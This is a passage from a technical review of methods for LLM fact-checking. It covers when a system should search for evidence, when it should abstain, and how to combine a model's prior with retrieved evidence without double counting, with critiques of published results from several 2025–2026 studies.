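Xie and colleagues also tried to curb overconfidence by requiring at least one or two searches. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on the development set of 472 true and 159 false claims:

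| Requirement | Search cost | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | F1 on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.44 | 74% | 84% | 0.67 |
| At least one search | $0.83 | 78% | 81% | 0.67 |
| At least two searches | $0.87 | 77% | 79% | 0.64 |

They conclude that most claims don't need extensive searching and that extra results can add noise. F1 hides a trade-off, however. Requiring one search caught about 6 more false claims but wrongly rejected about 14 more true ones. If accepting a false claim costs 10 units and rejecting a true one costs 2, the change saves about 32 units. The roughly 370 additional searches would cost 185 units at 0.5 each, so the requirement still wouldn't pay. It could pay for a publisher to whom a false claim in print costs far more. (The cost in the last row corresponds to only about 1.3 searches per claim, so the program apparently didn't always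 enforce the second search.)

### Certainty and consistency

In FIRE, the model's own sense of confidence decides whether to search. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, replace it with two measurements, which they call PCC. The first, certainty, comes from the token probabilities of the verdict. The program adds up the probabilities of all spellings of "True" and of all spellings of "False", and looks at the two most probable tokens:

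- If both tokens stand for the same verdict, certainty = 1.
- Otherwise, certainty = |p(True) − p(False)|.

Setting the certainty to 1 when the two most probable tokens give the same verdict can greatly overstate it. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.40, "true" 0.35 and "False" 0.25. The certainty is 1, although the difference between the verdicts' total probabilities is only 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. A tiny change in the probabilities can also make the certainty jump. With "True" at 0.40, "False" at 0.31 and "true" at 0.29, the certainty is 0.38. If "False" and "true" swap values, it becomes 1. Using the difference in every case would avoid both problems.

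The second measurement, consistency, tests whether the model's explanations change with the assumption it is given. The program asks for several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true, and several on the assumption that it is false. A separate model estimates the probability that each pair of explanations, one from each group, contradict each other:

consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

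A model can be asked to explain the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. A model that knows the answer may write both times that the capital is Canberra, which gives it a high consistency score. A model that invents support for whichever assumption it receives will contradict itself and get a low score. But a high score doesn't necessarily show knowledge, because vague explanations can also score highly if they contain nothing definite to contradict.

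Two thresholds, which Wang and colleagues chose by looking at the distribution of the scores, divide claims into four groups:

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers without a search |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations contradict each other most |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing and searches for that |
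| Low | Low | Starts a deep search, with repeated queries and checks on whether the evidence is sufficient |

The second row is meant to catch confident but wrong judgements, which a system using only token probabilities would accept without a search.

To measure calibration, Wang and colleagues combined certainty and consistency into one score using a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The combined score was better calibrated than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of five models and three datasets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.235 for stated confidence and 0.129 for the combined score.

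Consistency accounts for most of the improvement. Used alone, it had an ECE of 0.106 in the same SciFact test and beat the combined score in 9 of the 15 combinations. Certainty alone was worse than stated confidence in 7 of the 15, possibly in part because the first case in its formula is faulty.

The full system usually detected false claims better than FIRE. Each cell gives the F1 score on false claims, for FIRE first and then for PCC:

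| Model | SciFact | FELM-WK | HoVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.61 |

The gain for GPT-4o on HoVER is notable because these claims require the model to combine four facts. FIRE did better with GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B on SciFact, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash on HoVER. The samples contained only 187 claims from SciFact and 190 from HoVER, so differences of two or three points in either direction may be due to chance.

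PCC also searches differently from FIRE, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better decisions about when to search. In a separate test where both systems used FIRE's search module, PCC still had higher macro F1 on three datasets with both GPT-4o models. This suggests that the confidence measure itself helps.

It is less clear which type of search works better. For claims with high certainty and low consistency, targeted queries beat the deep search on all three datasets, for example by 0.67 to 0.55 on FELM-WK. For claims with low certainty and high consistency, the deep search did better on every dataset according to the paper's text, but in its table targeted queries did better on two of the three.

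Wang and colleagues don't report how many searches PCC saves. The system has to measure consistency for every claim. With three explanations on each side, the model writes six explanations and the comparison model runs 18 times. If each search uses 0.5 units of resources and the measurement lets the system skip 45% of searches, it saves an average of 0.225 units per claim. The measurement has to use less than that to reduce the total. The method also needs token probabilities, which many current commercial models no longer provide.

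### Cheaper ways to decide

Asking for a judgement during claim extraction reduces the computation needed to decide whether to search. In *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the model labels each claim with one of six options, including "likely supported" and "unsure". The system skips the search only if the label is definite, such as "supported", and its token probability exceeds a threshold. A "likely supported" label triggers a search, however high its probability.

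FaStfact used an average of about 5,600 tokens per text, compared with 49,600 for SAFE, partly because it extracts claims from longer passages instead of single sentences. The average factuality score it gave was 0.780, close to the human annotators' 0.792, though errors on individual claims can cancel out in an average.

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide whether to search for evidence for each group of claims. The model marks its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low and groups claims about the same subject. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it answers directly. Otherwise, it searches once for the group and can reuse the evidence for later claims. Five claims about the Derna flood might need only one search, which would make s much smaller per claim.

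With Qwen3-8B, the full method made 4.1 searches per text. Removing the confidence check raised this to 7.7 and lowered macro F1 slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72. The check therefore avoided almost half the searches without reducing accuracy.

Low confidence before a search doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate after it. On a different dataset, the final verdicts were right for 85% of the high-confidence claims, 67% of the medium-confidence ones and 80% of the low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often concern familiar subjects, where a search returns many pages that don't settle the claim. For example, a search to check whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922. Searches for obscure names can return more precise results.

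The 85% falls just short of the 0.87 threshold in the worked example, but that threshold assumed an error rate of 8% after a search. If the model misjudged 15% of these claims after a search, the threshold would be 0.80 and skipping the search would be justified. A developer would have to search for evidence on the high-confidence claims too, and compare the results, to find out the actual error rate.

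### Declining to give a verdict

A system can also pass a claim to a person. For the village in the earlier example, answering and searching would each cost about 5 units, so it is better to ask a person if they can settle the question for 2. More generally, a system should hand over a claim when its probability of error times C exceeds the cost of human review, which here means a probability of error above 20%. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes such a fixed cost as a special case of deferral, since the person taking over can also make mistakes.

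Research on selective prediction measures such systems by coverage, the share of claims that receive a verdict, and selective risk, the average loss on those claims. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) sets the goal as the lowest selective risk for a required level of coverage. Both measures are necessary because a system could reach a very low risk by answering only the easiest claims.

Yang tested this with GPT-5.4 on the 95 claims. His agent could search the web, look up scientific papers and run code, and it could answer "uncertain". It gave a verdict on 89 claims (93.7% coverage), and 97.8% of those verdicts were right. Yang sees this as a useful trade-off between coverage and reliability.

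Abstaining on six claims did not give the agent fewer errors than plain web search. The agent made 2 errors in its 89 verdicts, and plain search made 2 across all 95 claims. With a penalty of 10 units per error and 2 per human review, plain search would total 20 units and the agent 32, not counting the searches. Five of the six abstentions involved weak sources such as news pages or forums, but weak evidence wasn't a good predictor of plain search failing. The test is too small to show whether abstention would help on harder claims.

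If the decision is left to the model, it may also misjudge whether the evidence is sufficient. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites earlier findings that large models often give a wrong answer when the evidence is insufficient, while small ones may abstain even when it is sufficient. Models can also be right without sufficient evidence because they remember the answer. Abstaining after every failed search would discard those correct judgements, so the prior score is still useful at that point.

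### Errors that no search will catch

The most harmful errors are confident ones, because the system skips the search that might have corrected them. Suppose two models are each wrong about 200 of 1,000 claims, and each skips the search for the 600 claims it is most confident about. The first model is wrong about 5% of those 600, or 30 claims, and the second about 20%, or 120. If searching leaves 8% of the other 400 claims wrong, or 32, the first system ends up with 62 errors and the second with 152, although both models were equally accurate before the search.

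Better searching can't reduce the 120 errors, because the system never searches for evidence on those claims. Confident errors can be common even in strong models. Zheng and colleagues found that, without a search, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of unsupported claims on one benchmark and 42% on another, though some unsupported claims may be true. The system should always search for evidence on claims about things that may have changed, such as who runs a company, whatever their score.

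The problem won't show up in the system's own records either, because they contain evidence only for the claims it searched. Published figures on skipped searches seem to come only from benchmarks, not from fact-checking services in daily use. DeVerna and colleagues mention that Snopes and other professional organisations are testing language models or adding AI to their work, but we can't tell from such reports how often a confident judgement is wrong in practice.

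A service can measure this by searching for evidence on a random 5% of the claims it would otherwise skip. In the example, searching for 30 of the 600 claims costs 15 units, compared with 300 for the better model's 30 errors. The search can also be wrong, so a person has to decide which is right when it contradicts the judgement. After 10,000 incoming claims, the service would have checked 300 skipped ones. If 5% of those were wrong, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points, small enough to tell the first model from the second.

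## How should evidence change the prior?

After searching, a system has to combine the prior score with the evidence it found. Under Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. The resulting probability will be wrong if the system counts the same information twice, which can go unnoticed.

### Two pieces of evidence for one claim

Take the claim that the collapse of two dams caused the flooding in Derna, with a raw prior score of 0.9. In Hou and colleagues' table, a score that high only doubles the odds. At a base rate of 50%, the recalibrated prior is therefore 0.67, or odds of 2 to 1. Suppose the search finds a news agency's report that supports the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and an engineering study that also supports it, with a ratio of 4:

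2 × 3 × 4 = 24

Odds of 24 to 1 are a probability of 0.96. Without recalibration, the starting odds would be the raw score's 9 to 1, and the same evidence would raise them to 108 to 1, a probability of 0.99. The estimated chance of error would then be less than 1% instead of 4%.

A developer can estimate the likelihood ratios by running the search on labelled claims. If it returns a supporting news report for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the ratio is 3. Finding no such report is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.5, because it happens for 40% of true claims and 80% of false ones. That would lower the odds for the Derna claim from 2:1 to 1:1.

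As with the scores in a belief tree, multiplying is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth of the claim. The same condition applies to the prior score, because it reflects evidence the model read in training.

### Sources that copy each other

If three newspapers print the agency's report word for word, the search may return all three. A program that treats them as independent multiplies the prior odds of 2 to 1 by 3 for each copy and gets 54 to 1, a probability of 0.98. It should multiply by 3 only once, which gives 6 to 1, or 0.86, because the extra copies add no evidence.

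Such copies are common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is higher, since the sample left out most of the collection, including many of the matching articles.

They also showed language models false claims about invented people, so the models had little evidence except the reports in the prompt. With one report, the small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of these claims and phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reports from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. Adding a note that all three came from one wire story made no significant difference for either model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected or declined to judge every claim when the note was included.

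Removing the copies before the model reads the evidence is more reliable. When Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles and kept one report from each group of copies, phi4 accepted 9% of the copied false claims instead of about 60%, and its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Copies are harder to find when they have been reworded. Text matching caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that phi4 had paraphrased.

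Reports from one source may also be only partly dependent, as when several journalists interview the same official. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what such reports are worth. In their model, a source is right with a certain probability, and each report repeats the source's version but sometimes gets it wrong. A single report is always right 65% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The table shows the effect of three agreeing reports from one source, starting from even odds:

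| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 0.65 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the source is right about 75% of the time and each report misstates the source about 20% of the time. Three agreeing reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 2.87. Even a hundred agreeing reports could not raise the ratio above about 3 (0.75/0.25), because they can only show what the source said.

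A formula for normally distributed errors gives a quick approximation. With k reports and a correlation of ρ:

worth in independent reports = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the two middle rows it gives 1.88 and 1.36, slightly too much.

The common remedy of counting each source once discards information when the reports are partly independent. Shao and colleagues compared two simple rules with the exact answer. Using only each source's first report was less accurate than counting every report in full at correlations of 0 and 0.3, but more accurate at 0.6 and 1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated how the reports depended on each other. Telling both models to count each source once made them less accurate when the reports were independent.

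Real search results rarely come with a figure for how correlated they are. Medical reviewers face the same problem when several articles describe one trial. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), the advice in the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing clinical evidence, is to link the articles but keep the useful information from each. A fact-checking system could likewise group reports by source and estimate one likelihood ratio for each group.

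### A source the model has already read

The prior score may already reflect the document that the search returns. Suppose the base rate is 50% and the model's odds of 2 to 1 come entirely from reading the agency's report during training. The search then returns that report, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. The correct answer is 3 to 1, or 0.75, because the model's memory was an imperfect copy of the report and adds no information once the report is available.

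The search still raised the probability from 0.67 to 0.75, since reading a text is more reliable than remembering it. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) measured a similar benefit in small models (728 million to 3 billion parameters). Retrieving documents from the models' own training data gave 72 to 92% of the median improvement from retrieving documents they had not seen. A familiar source should therefore still count as evidence, but in the Derna example it should multiply the odds by 1.5 rather than 3.

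Developers rarely know which documents a model was trained on. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tests for memorization by replacing names in 2,795 real-world claims with placeholders and comparing the prior scores before and after. A sharp fall in a claim's score suggests that the model had memorized how the claim turned out. The test is inconclusive because a claim without names is also harder to judge. If journalists have already checked a claim, their published verdict may even be in the training data. If a search then finds the same article, using it as evidence would count that verdict twice.

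A developer can avoid counting the same evidence twice, whatever the model was trained on, by measuring the likelihood ratio among claims with similar prior scores. Across all claims, the search might find a supporting report for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a ratio of 3. Among claims that the model scores above 0.9, the figures might be 90% and 60%, a ratio of 1.5, because widely repeated errors get into both the training data and the search results. The developer would then multiply the prior odds of those claims by 1.5 instead of 3.

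### A verdict that already contains the prior

A verifier has knowledge from training as well as the evidence it is shown. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked verifiers to name the sentences that justified their verdicts, then removed those sentences and asked again. The verdict should have changed to "not enough information", but the models often kept the original verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence or none at all. They may not have relied on memory in every case, because other sentences in the document could sometimes have supported the verdict.

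Suppose such a verifier correctly combines prior odds of 2 to 1 with the agency's report and gives a probability of 0.86, or odds of 6 to 1. If the program treats this verdict as new evidence and multiplies its odds by the prior odds again, the result is 12 to 1, or a probability of 0.92.

The same mistake can occur when two verifiers read different passages. The one that reads the agency's report arrives at 2 × 3, or 6 to 1, and the one that reads the engineering study arrives at 2 × 4, or 8 to 1. Their product, 48 to 1, contains the prior twice. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the correction:

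combined odds = first odds × second odds / prior odds

This restores the 24 to 1 of the original calculation. Each additional verifier requires one more division by the prior odds. The formula assumes that the verifiers are well calibrated, start from the same prior and read independent evidence.

Counting the prior twice can also make the result too low. If the prior is 0.2, its odds are 0.25, and the same two passages bring the verifiers to odds of 0.75 and 1. Multiplying these gives odds of 0.75, a probability of 0.43, so the system would reject the claim. Dividing the product by the prior odds gives odds of 3, a probability of 0.75, and the system would accept it. When the prior is 0.5, its odds are 1 and the mistake has no effect. If the verifiers' common prior is the base rate, the error will not show up on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims.

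The division is correct only if the verifier used the prior. If it judged the passage alone, there is no prior to divide out. Here too, a developer can measure how often the verifier answers "supported" for true claims and for false claims with similar prior scores, and use the ratio of the two rates in place of the verifier's own probability.

Asking several verifiers about one passage doesn't create new evidence. If two verifiers read the same passage and both give 0.8, the combined estimate should still be 0.8, not the 0.94 that multiplying their odds would give. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models from the same family, or models that share a document collection or a tool, may provide much less information than the same number of independent models.

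Accuracy is a poor test for mistakes in combining probabilities. For reported probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, Tammet and colleagues get 0.55 by averaging and 0.63 by multiplying the odds. Both results count as "true" at a threshold of 0.5, so only a measure that uses the probabilities, such as the Brier score, can show which rule fits better.

### AutoDiscovery's counting rule

AutoDiscovery uses no likelihood ratios. It pools the n true/false answers that the model gives before an experiment with the n it gives afterwards:

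probability = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

Here k₁ is the number of "true" answers before the experiment and k₂ the number after it.

Agarwal and colleagues first measured surprise by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Beta curves before and after the experiment. The divergence is zero when the curves are identical and grows as the new curve moves to values that were improbable under the old one. A result counted as a surprise only if the curve's mean also reached or crossed 0.5. In a study with more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the findings that surprised the model also surprised people with advanced degrees in technical subjects.

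The divergence depends heavily on the number of answers. If eight of ten answers are "true" before the experiment and one of ten after it, the divergence is about 2.4. If the counts are 80 and 10 out of 100, it is about 26, although the mean falls by only slightly more (0.34 instead of 0.30). In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the divergence with the change in the mean, divided by the largest change that the settings allow. They also dropped the all-or-nothing threshold, so that results close to 0.5 still contribute to the search.

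The same revision added an evidence weight, w, which multiplies the answers collected after the experiment:

probability = (1 + k₁ + w × k₂) / (2 + n + w × n)

With the original weight of 1, the rule is very conservative. If the model answers "false" 30 times before the experiment and "true" 30 times after it, the result is 31/62, or exactly 0.5, even though the model's answers have completely reversed. A weight of 2 gives 61/92, or 0.66, and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.34. The researcher chooses the weight w, whereas a likelihood ratio depends on how well the experiment separates true hypotheses from false ones.

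The rule can also count the prior twice, because the later answers may already reflect it. Suppose 20 of 30 answers are "true" before the model sees the evidence, and 26 of 30 (0.87) are "true" after it updates correctly. The program would report 47/62, or 0.76, because adding the earlier answers again pulls the estimate back towards the prior.

### A strong prior and balanced evidence

Agarwal and colleagues defend the counting rule with a test of GPT-4o on the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan". The model's prior was 0.96. They then gave it 25 facts for the hypothesis and 25 against. Asked directly, the model gave 0.51, while the counting rule gave 0.74. They conclude that the model ignored its strong prior, and that the program therefore needs to update the prior explicitly.

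A simple calculation approximately reproduces the published figures. If all 30 answers are "true" before the facts are given, the prior is 31/32, or 0.97. If 15 of 30 are "true" afterwards, the rule gives 46/62, or 0.74.

Agarwal and colleagues intended the facts to be perfectly uncertain evidence, meaning equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and Bayes' rule would keep the probability that the hypothesis is true at 0.96 rather than lower it to 0.74. A drop to 0.74 would require the facts to be about eight times as probable if the hypothesis were false. The test does suggest that the model gave its prior too little weight, but the counting rule also underweights it, to a lesser degree.

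An even split between supporting and opposing facts doesn't always have a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose someone draws 50 facts at random, and each fact has an 80% chance of supporting the hypothesis if it is true but only a 50% chance if it is false. A split of 25 to 25 would then be about 70,000 times as probable if the hypothesis were false, and the prior of 0.96 should fall to nearly zero. In the actual test, the researchers chose the split, so it carried no information about health. But if GPT-4o took the facts for a random sample, lowering its estimate was reasonable.

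The counting rule is suited instead to estimating an unknown rate, such as the share of countries in which health strongly predicts lifespan. If it does so in all of the first 30 countries examined and in 15 of the next 30, then 46/62 is a sensible estimate of that share. The even split in the second 30 should lower an estimate that was close to 1 after the first 30, whereas balanced evidence should not change the probability of a single hypothesis.

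To estimate a rate, however, the program should count countries or studies rather than the model's answers, because repeated answers about the same 50 facts are not new observations. If the program collected 300 answers after showing the facts, and half were "true", counting them would lower the estimate from 0.74 to 181/332, or 0.55.

Agarwal and colleagues define their quantity as the model's belief about the support for a hypothesis in a dataset, which allows both readings. Fact verification usually needs the probability that a single statement is true. For example, the collapse of the dams either caused the flooding in Derna or did not, so Bayes' rule applies. The claim that more than 10% of a country's dams are unsafe is also either true or false. Counts of inspected dams can help estimate the rate, but the system must then calculate the probability that the rate is above 10%. AutoDiscovery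 mainly needs to decide which hypotheses to explore next, so a rule can be useful to it without giving correct probabilities.

### Asking the model for likelihoods

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and labelled claims to estimate it from may be lacking. A system can instead ask the model how well the evidence fits each possible answer. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried this on questions about future events. For each search result, the program asked Gemini 3 Flash to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, and in a separate call how typical it would be if not. The two ratings, r₁ and r₀, give the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

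λ = ln((r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5))

Ratings of 8 and 3 give a ratio of 8.5/3.5, or 2.4. Adding 0.5 to each rating prevents a zero from producing an infinite ratio and limits the evidence to a factor of 21. When Murphy asked for the log-ratio directly, the answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

The program then adds the values to the log-odds of the prior, after multiplying them by a damping coefficient α:

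log-odds after = log-odds before + α × (sum of all λ)

A coefficient α below 1 weakens every piece of evidence. At α = 0.35, a likelihood ratio of 2.4 shrinks to 1.4, and the maximum of 21 shrinks to 2.9. If three reports are exact copies, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, then α = 1/3 correctly multiplies the odds by 3, the cube root of 3 × 3 × 3. But it would also multiply the odds by 3 if the reports were independent, when the correct factor is 27. A low α also corrects for exaggerated ratings, so when a low α works best, we can't tell from that alone whether the problem was overlapping evidence or exaggerated ratings.

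Murphy compared several versions on 80 questions, using the same search results for each. The table gives the Brier index, 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), for which higher is better and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50:

| Method | Best α | Brier index | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone (market price or 0.5) | – | 63.1 | 0.117 |
| Ratings of each search result by itself | 0.05 | 63.1 | 0.114 |
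| Ratings of summarised results, given the earlier evidence | 0.35 | 65.7 | 0.103 |
| The forecasting agent's own updated probability | – | 70.4 | 0.083 |

When the model rated each search result separately, the best coefficient was so small that the evidence barely changed the forecast. Showing the model the earlier evidence allowed a larger coefficient and improved the forecasts, as one would expect if search results repeat each other. Still, the best version improved forecasts only about a third as much as having the agent revise its own probability after each search. Murphy chose the coefficient, α, on the same 80 questions used to evaluate the forecasts, which if anything overstates the explicit method's performance. But he used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro for most of his agent experiments, so part of the gap may come from the choice of model.

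*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) got the opposite result. Its program also gives the model one piece of evidence at a time, but the model describes the strength of each piece in words, and fixed rules convert those words into likelihoods. Where no reliable historical data exist, the prior comes from a separate model call without the evidence, so that no evidence is counted twice. The model also names the source behind each item, and the program keeps one item per source. On a set of forecasting and research questions, this method had an ECE of 0.088 and a Brier score of 0.206, compared with 0.184 and 0.269 for a single forecast from all the evidence. Without the limit of one item per source, the ECE was 0.158. Halving or doubling the strength of all the likelihoods made little difference, with Brier scores of 0.217 and 0.214 respectively.

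The two studies compared the explicit method with different baselines. Chen and colleagues used a model that reads everything once and answers, while Murphy used an agent that wrote down a probability and a summary of the evidence and revised both after each step. A developer who already has such an agent may gain nothing from separate likelihoods. Separate likelihoods are worth testing with a verifier that reads all the passages at once, provided the program first groups passages by source. Neither study tested claims about established facts.

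Separate likelihoods also fail when passages are informative only in combination. One passage might place the two dams on a certain river, and another might show that this river runs through Derna. Each alone barely changes the odds, but together they support the claim. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) measured this kind of loss. When agents reported probabilities from independent readings of a machine's condition, combining them with a correction for the shared prior information gave the exact answer in all 32 cases. When the task was to compare specifications to judge whether parts were compatible, combining probabilities was right in only 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications themselves was right in all 60.

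## How do models weigh their prior against evidence in practice?

Most fact-checking systems show the verifier a claim and some passages and accept its verdict, without calculating likelihood ratios. They therefore leave the weighting of prior knowledge against evidence to the model. Tests have found models both abandoning correct judgements because of false evidence and keeping wrong ones despite accurate evidence. How often each error occurs depends on the model, the researchers' choice of evidence and the wording of the prompt.

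### Confident or unsure, right or wrong

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases with a test called PAVE. Seven models each gave a bare judgement ("support" or "refute") on every claim ten times, at a temperature of 0.3. The claims came from PolitiFact, Snopes and QuanTemp, a collection of claims about numbers. Sun and colleagues counted a model as confident about a claim if all ten verdicts agreed, and as unsure otherwise.

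A separate prompt then asked for a verdict with a passage of evidence. The passage was accurate if the model had been wrong and false if it had been right. GPT-4o made the false passages, either by replacing names, dates and similar details in the accurate ones or by writing new text in favour of the wrong verdict. Two rates summarise the results:

- The correction rate is the share of wrong judgements that accurate evidence corrects.
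- The persistence rate is the share of right judgements that survive false evidence.

margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

A model that ignores every passage has a correction rate of 0 and a persistence rate of 1. These rates are reversed for a model that believes every passage, and both models have a margin of 0. A negative margin means that false evidence overturned correct judgements more often than accurate evidence overturned wrong ones.

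| Model | Right without evidence | Persistence, confident | Persistence, unsure | Correction, confident | Correction, unsure | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 72% | 44% | 41% | 67% | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 56% | 49% | 44% | 60% | +0.09 |
| Phi-4 | 42% | 49% | 49% | 43% | 59% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 51% | 61% | 30% | 47% | −0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 15% | 72% | 56% | 26% | 27% | −0.19 |
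| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 40% | 25% | 25% | 58% | −0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 30% | 33% | 31% | 40% | −0.66 |

DeepSeek-V3 was confidently wrong on 32% of the claims, and accurate evidence corrected only 41% of those errors. Evidence changed its judgement more often when it was unsure, whether the evidence was accurate or false. Accurate evidence corrected 67% of its unsure errors, but when shown false evidence it kept only 44% of its unsure correct judgements, compared with 72% of its confident ones. But false evidence misled Phi-4 equally often whether it was confident or unsure, and misled Qwen3-32B more often when it was confident.

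Qwen3-32B was the most accurate model without evidence, at 88% of the claims, but with false evidence it stayed right on only 45%, the same share as DeepSeek-V3. Its rates were unstable, however, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points, compared with 2 to 8 for DeepSeek-V3. Mistral 7B's accuracy of 15% is also suspicious, because guessing between two verdicts would give about 50%. The prompt or the scoring may have caused the low figure.

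Each published margin is the sum of a margin for confident judgements and a margin for unsure ones. DeepSeek-V3's 0.235 is the sum of 0.125 and 0.110, although the model was unsure about only 7% of the claims. Pooling the two groups before calculating the margin gives a range from +0.14 for DeepSeek-V3 to −0.36 for Llama 3 8B, and moves Qwen3-32B (−0.17) behind Mistral 7B (−0.11).

### Was the evidence equally strong?

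Some models may have negative margins because the false passages were often more direct than the accurate ones. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models give more weight to false evidence. For example, the benchmark labels as false the claim that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. The accurate passage states that Romney signed the law and that it became a blueprint for federal legislation, which doesn't settle whether it was bankrupting the state. The false passage that GPT-4o wrote to replace it describes rising premiums, limited access to care and broken promises. A model that keeps a wrong verdict after reading the accurate passage therefore isn't necessarily giving too much weight to its prior.

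Human reviewers checked 100 of the false passages and found that 88% clearly pointed to the intended wrong verdict. A similar check of the accurate passages would show how many failed corrections were due to the model rather than to unclear passages. Unclear passages affect the comparison between models less, because the passages for every model came from the same pool, though each model was tested on its own errors.

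The results also depend on the claims, so a developer can't treat the margin as a fixed property of a model. On 3,000 health claims from another dataset, accurate evidence corrected 74% of Llama 3 8B's confident errors, compared with 31% on the earlier one, and the model's published margin was −0.01 rather than −0.66. Size seems to help, since the margin increased with the number of parameters within the Llama 3 family and reached 0.50 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

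Sun and colleagues also collected 3,995 claims about events in 2024 and 2025, too recent to be in the models' training data, and kept those that the models wrongly rejected. After seeing accurate evidence, Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of the claims it had confidently rejected, while Phi-4 accepted only 24%. They conclude that models generally learn new facts more readily than they revise wrong beliefs. But all these claims are true, so a model that accepts any claim accompanied by a passage would get a perfect score. Adding false claims about recent events, with passages that refute them, would distinguish learning from indiscriminate acceptance.

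### Does unanimity show confidence?

A temperature of 0.3 exaggerates the model's preference for one answer, which makes unanimous verdicts much more likely. The table shows how often ten answers would all favour the more probable verdict:

| Model's probability for its preferred verdict | Unanimous at temperature 0.3 | Unanimous at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 3% |
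| 0.8 | 91% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 35% |

So PAVE's confident group probably includes many claims that the model gave a probability of only 0.7 or 0.8. Ten runs are also somewhat few, since with Llama 3 8B the share of unsure claims kept growing until about 20 runs.

Sun and colleagues checked the grouping on 500 claims with GPT-4o-mini, using five runs at a temperature of 1. The probabilities for unanimous claims clustered near 1, while those for the other claims were more spread out. This supports using unanimity as a rough substitute for the token probability, but it does not show whether a unanimous verdict is likely to be right.

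DeepSeek-V3's verdicts were right 65% of the time when unanimous and 48% when divided. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 65% and 41%. Unanimity is therefore some evidence that a verdict is right, but a system that treated it as near-certainty would be badly overconfident.

The problem is clearest with the recent events, which happened after both models were trained. GPT-4o-mini was still unanimous on 86% of the claims it wrongly rejected, and Phi-4 on 95%. That unanimity can't come from knowledge of the events. It more likely reflects a tendency to reject unfamiliar claims, like the low scores for both the claim about the village's population and its denial. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would give a finer measure than unanimity, but labelled claims are needed to test how well it predicts whether the model is right.

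### Choosing the more stable verdict

Sun and colleagues propose a remedy that compares how stable the model's answers are with and without the evidence. The program collects the probability of "True" K times in each condition and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when all K values are the same:

JSD = H(average probability) − average of H(each probability)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

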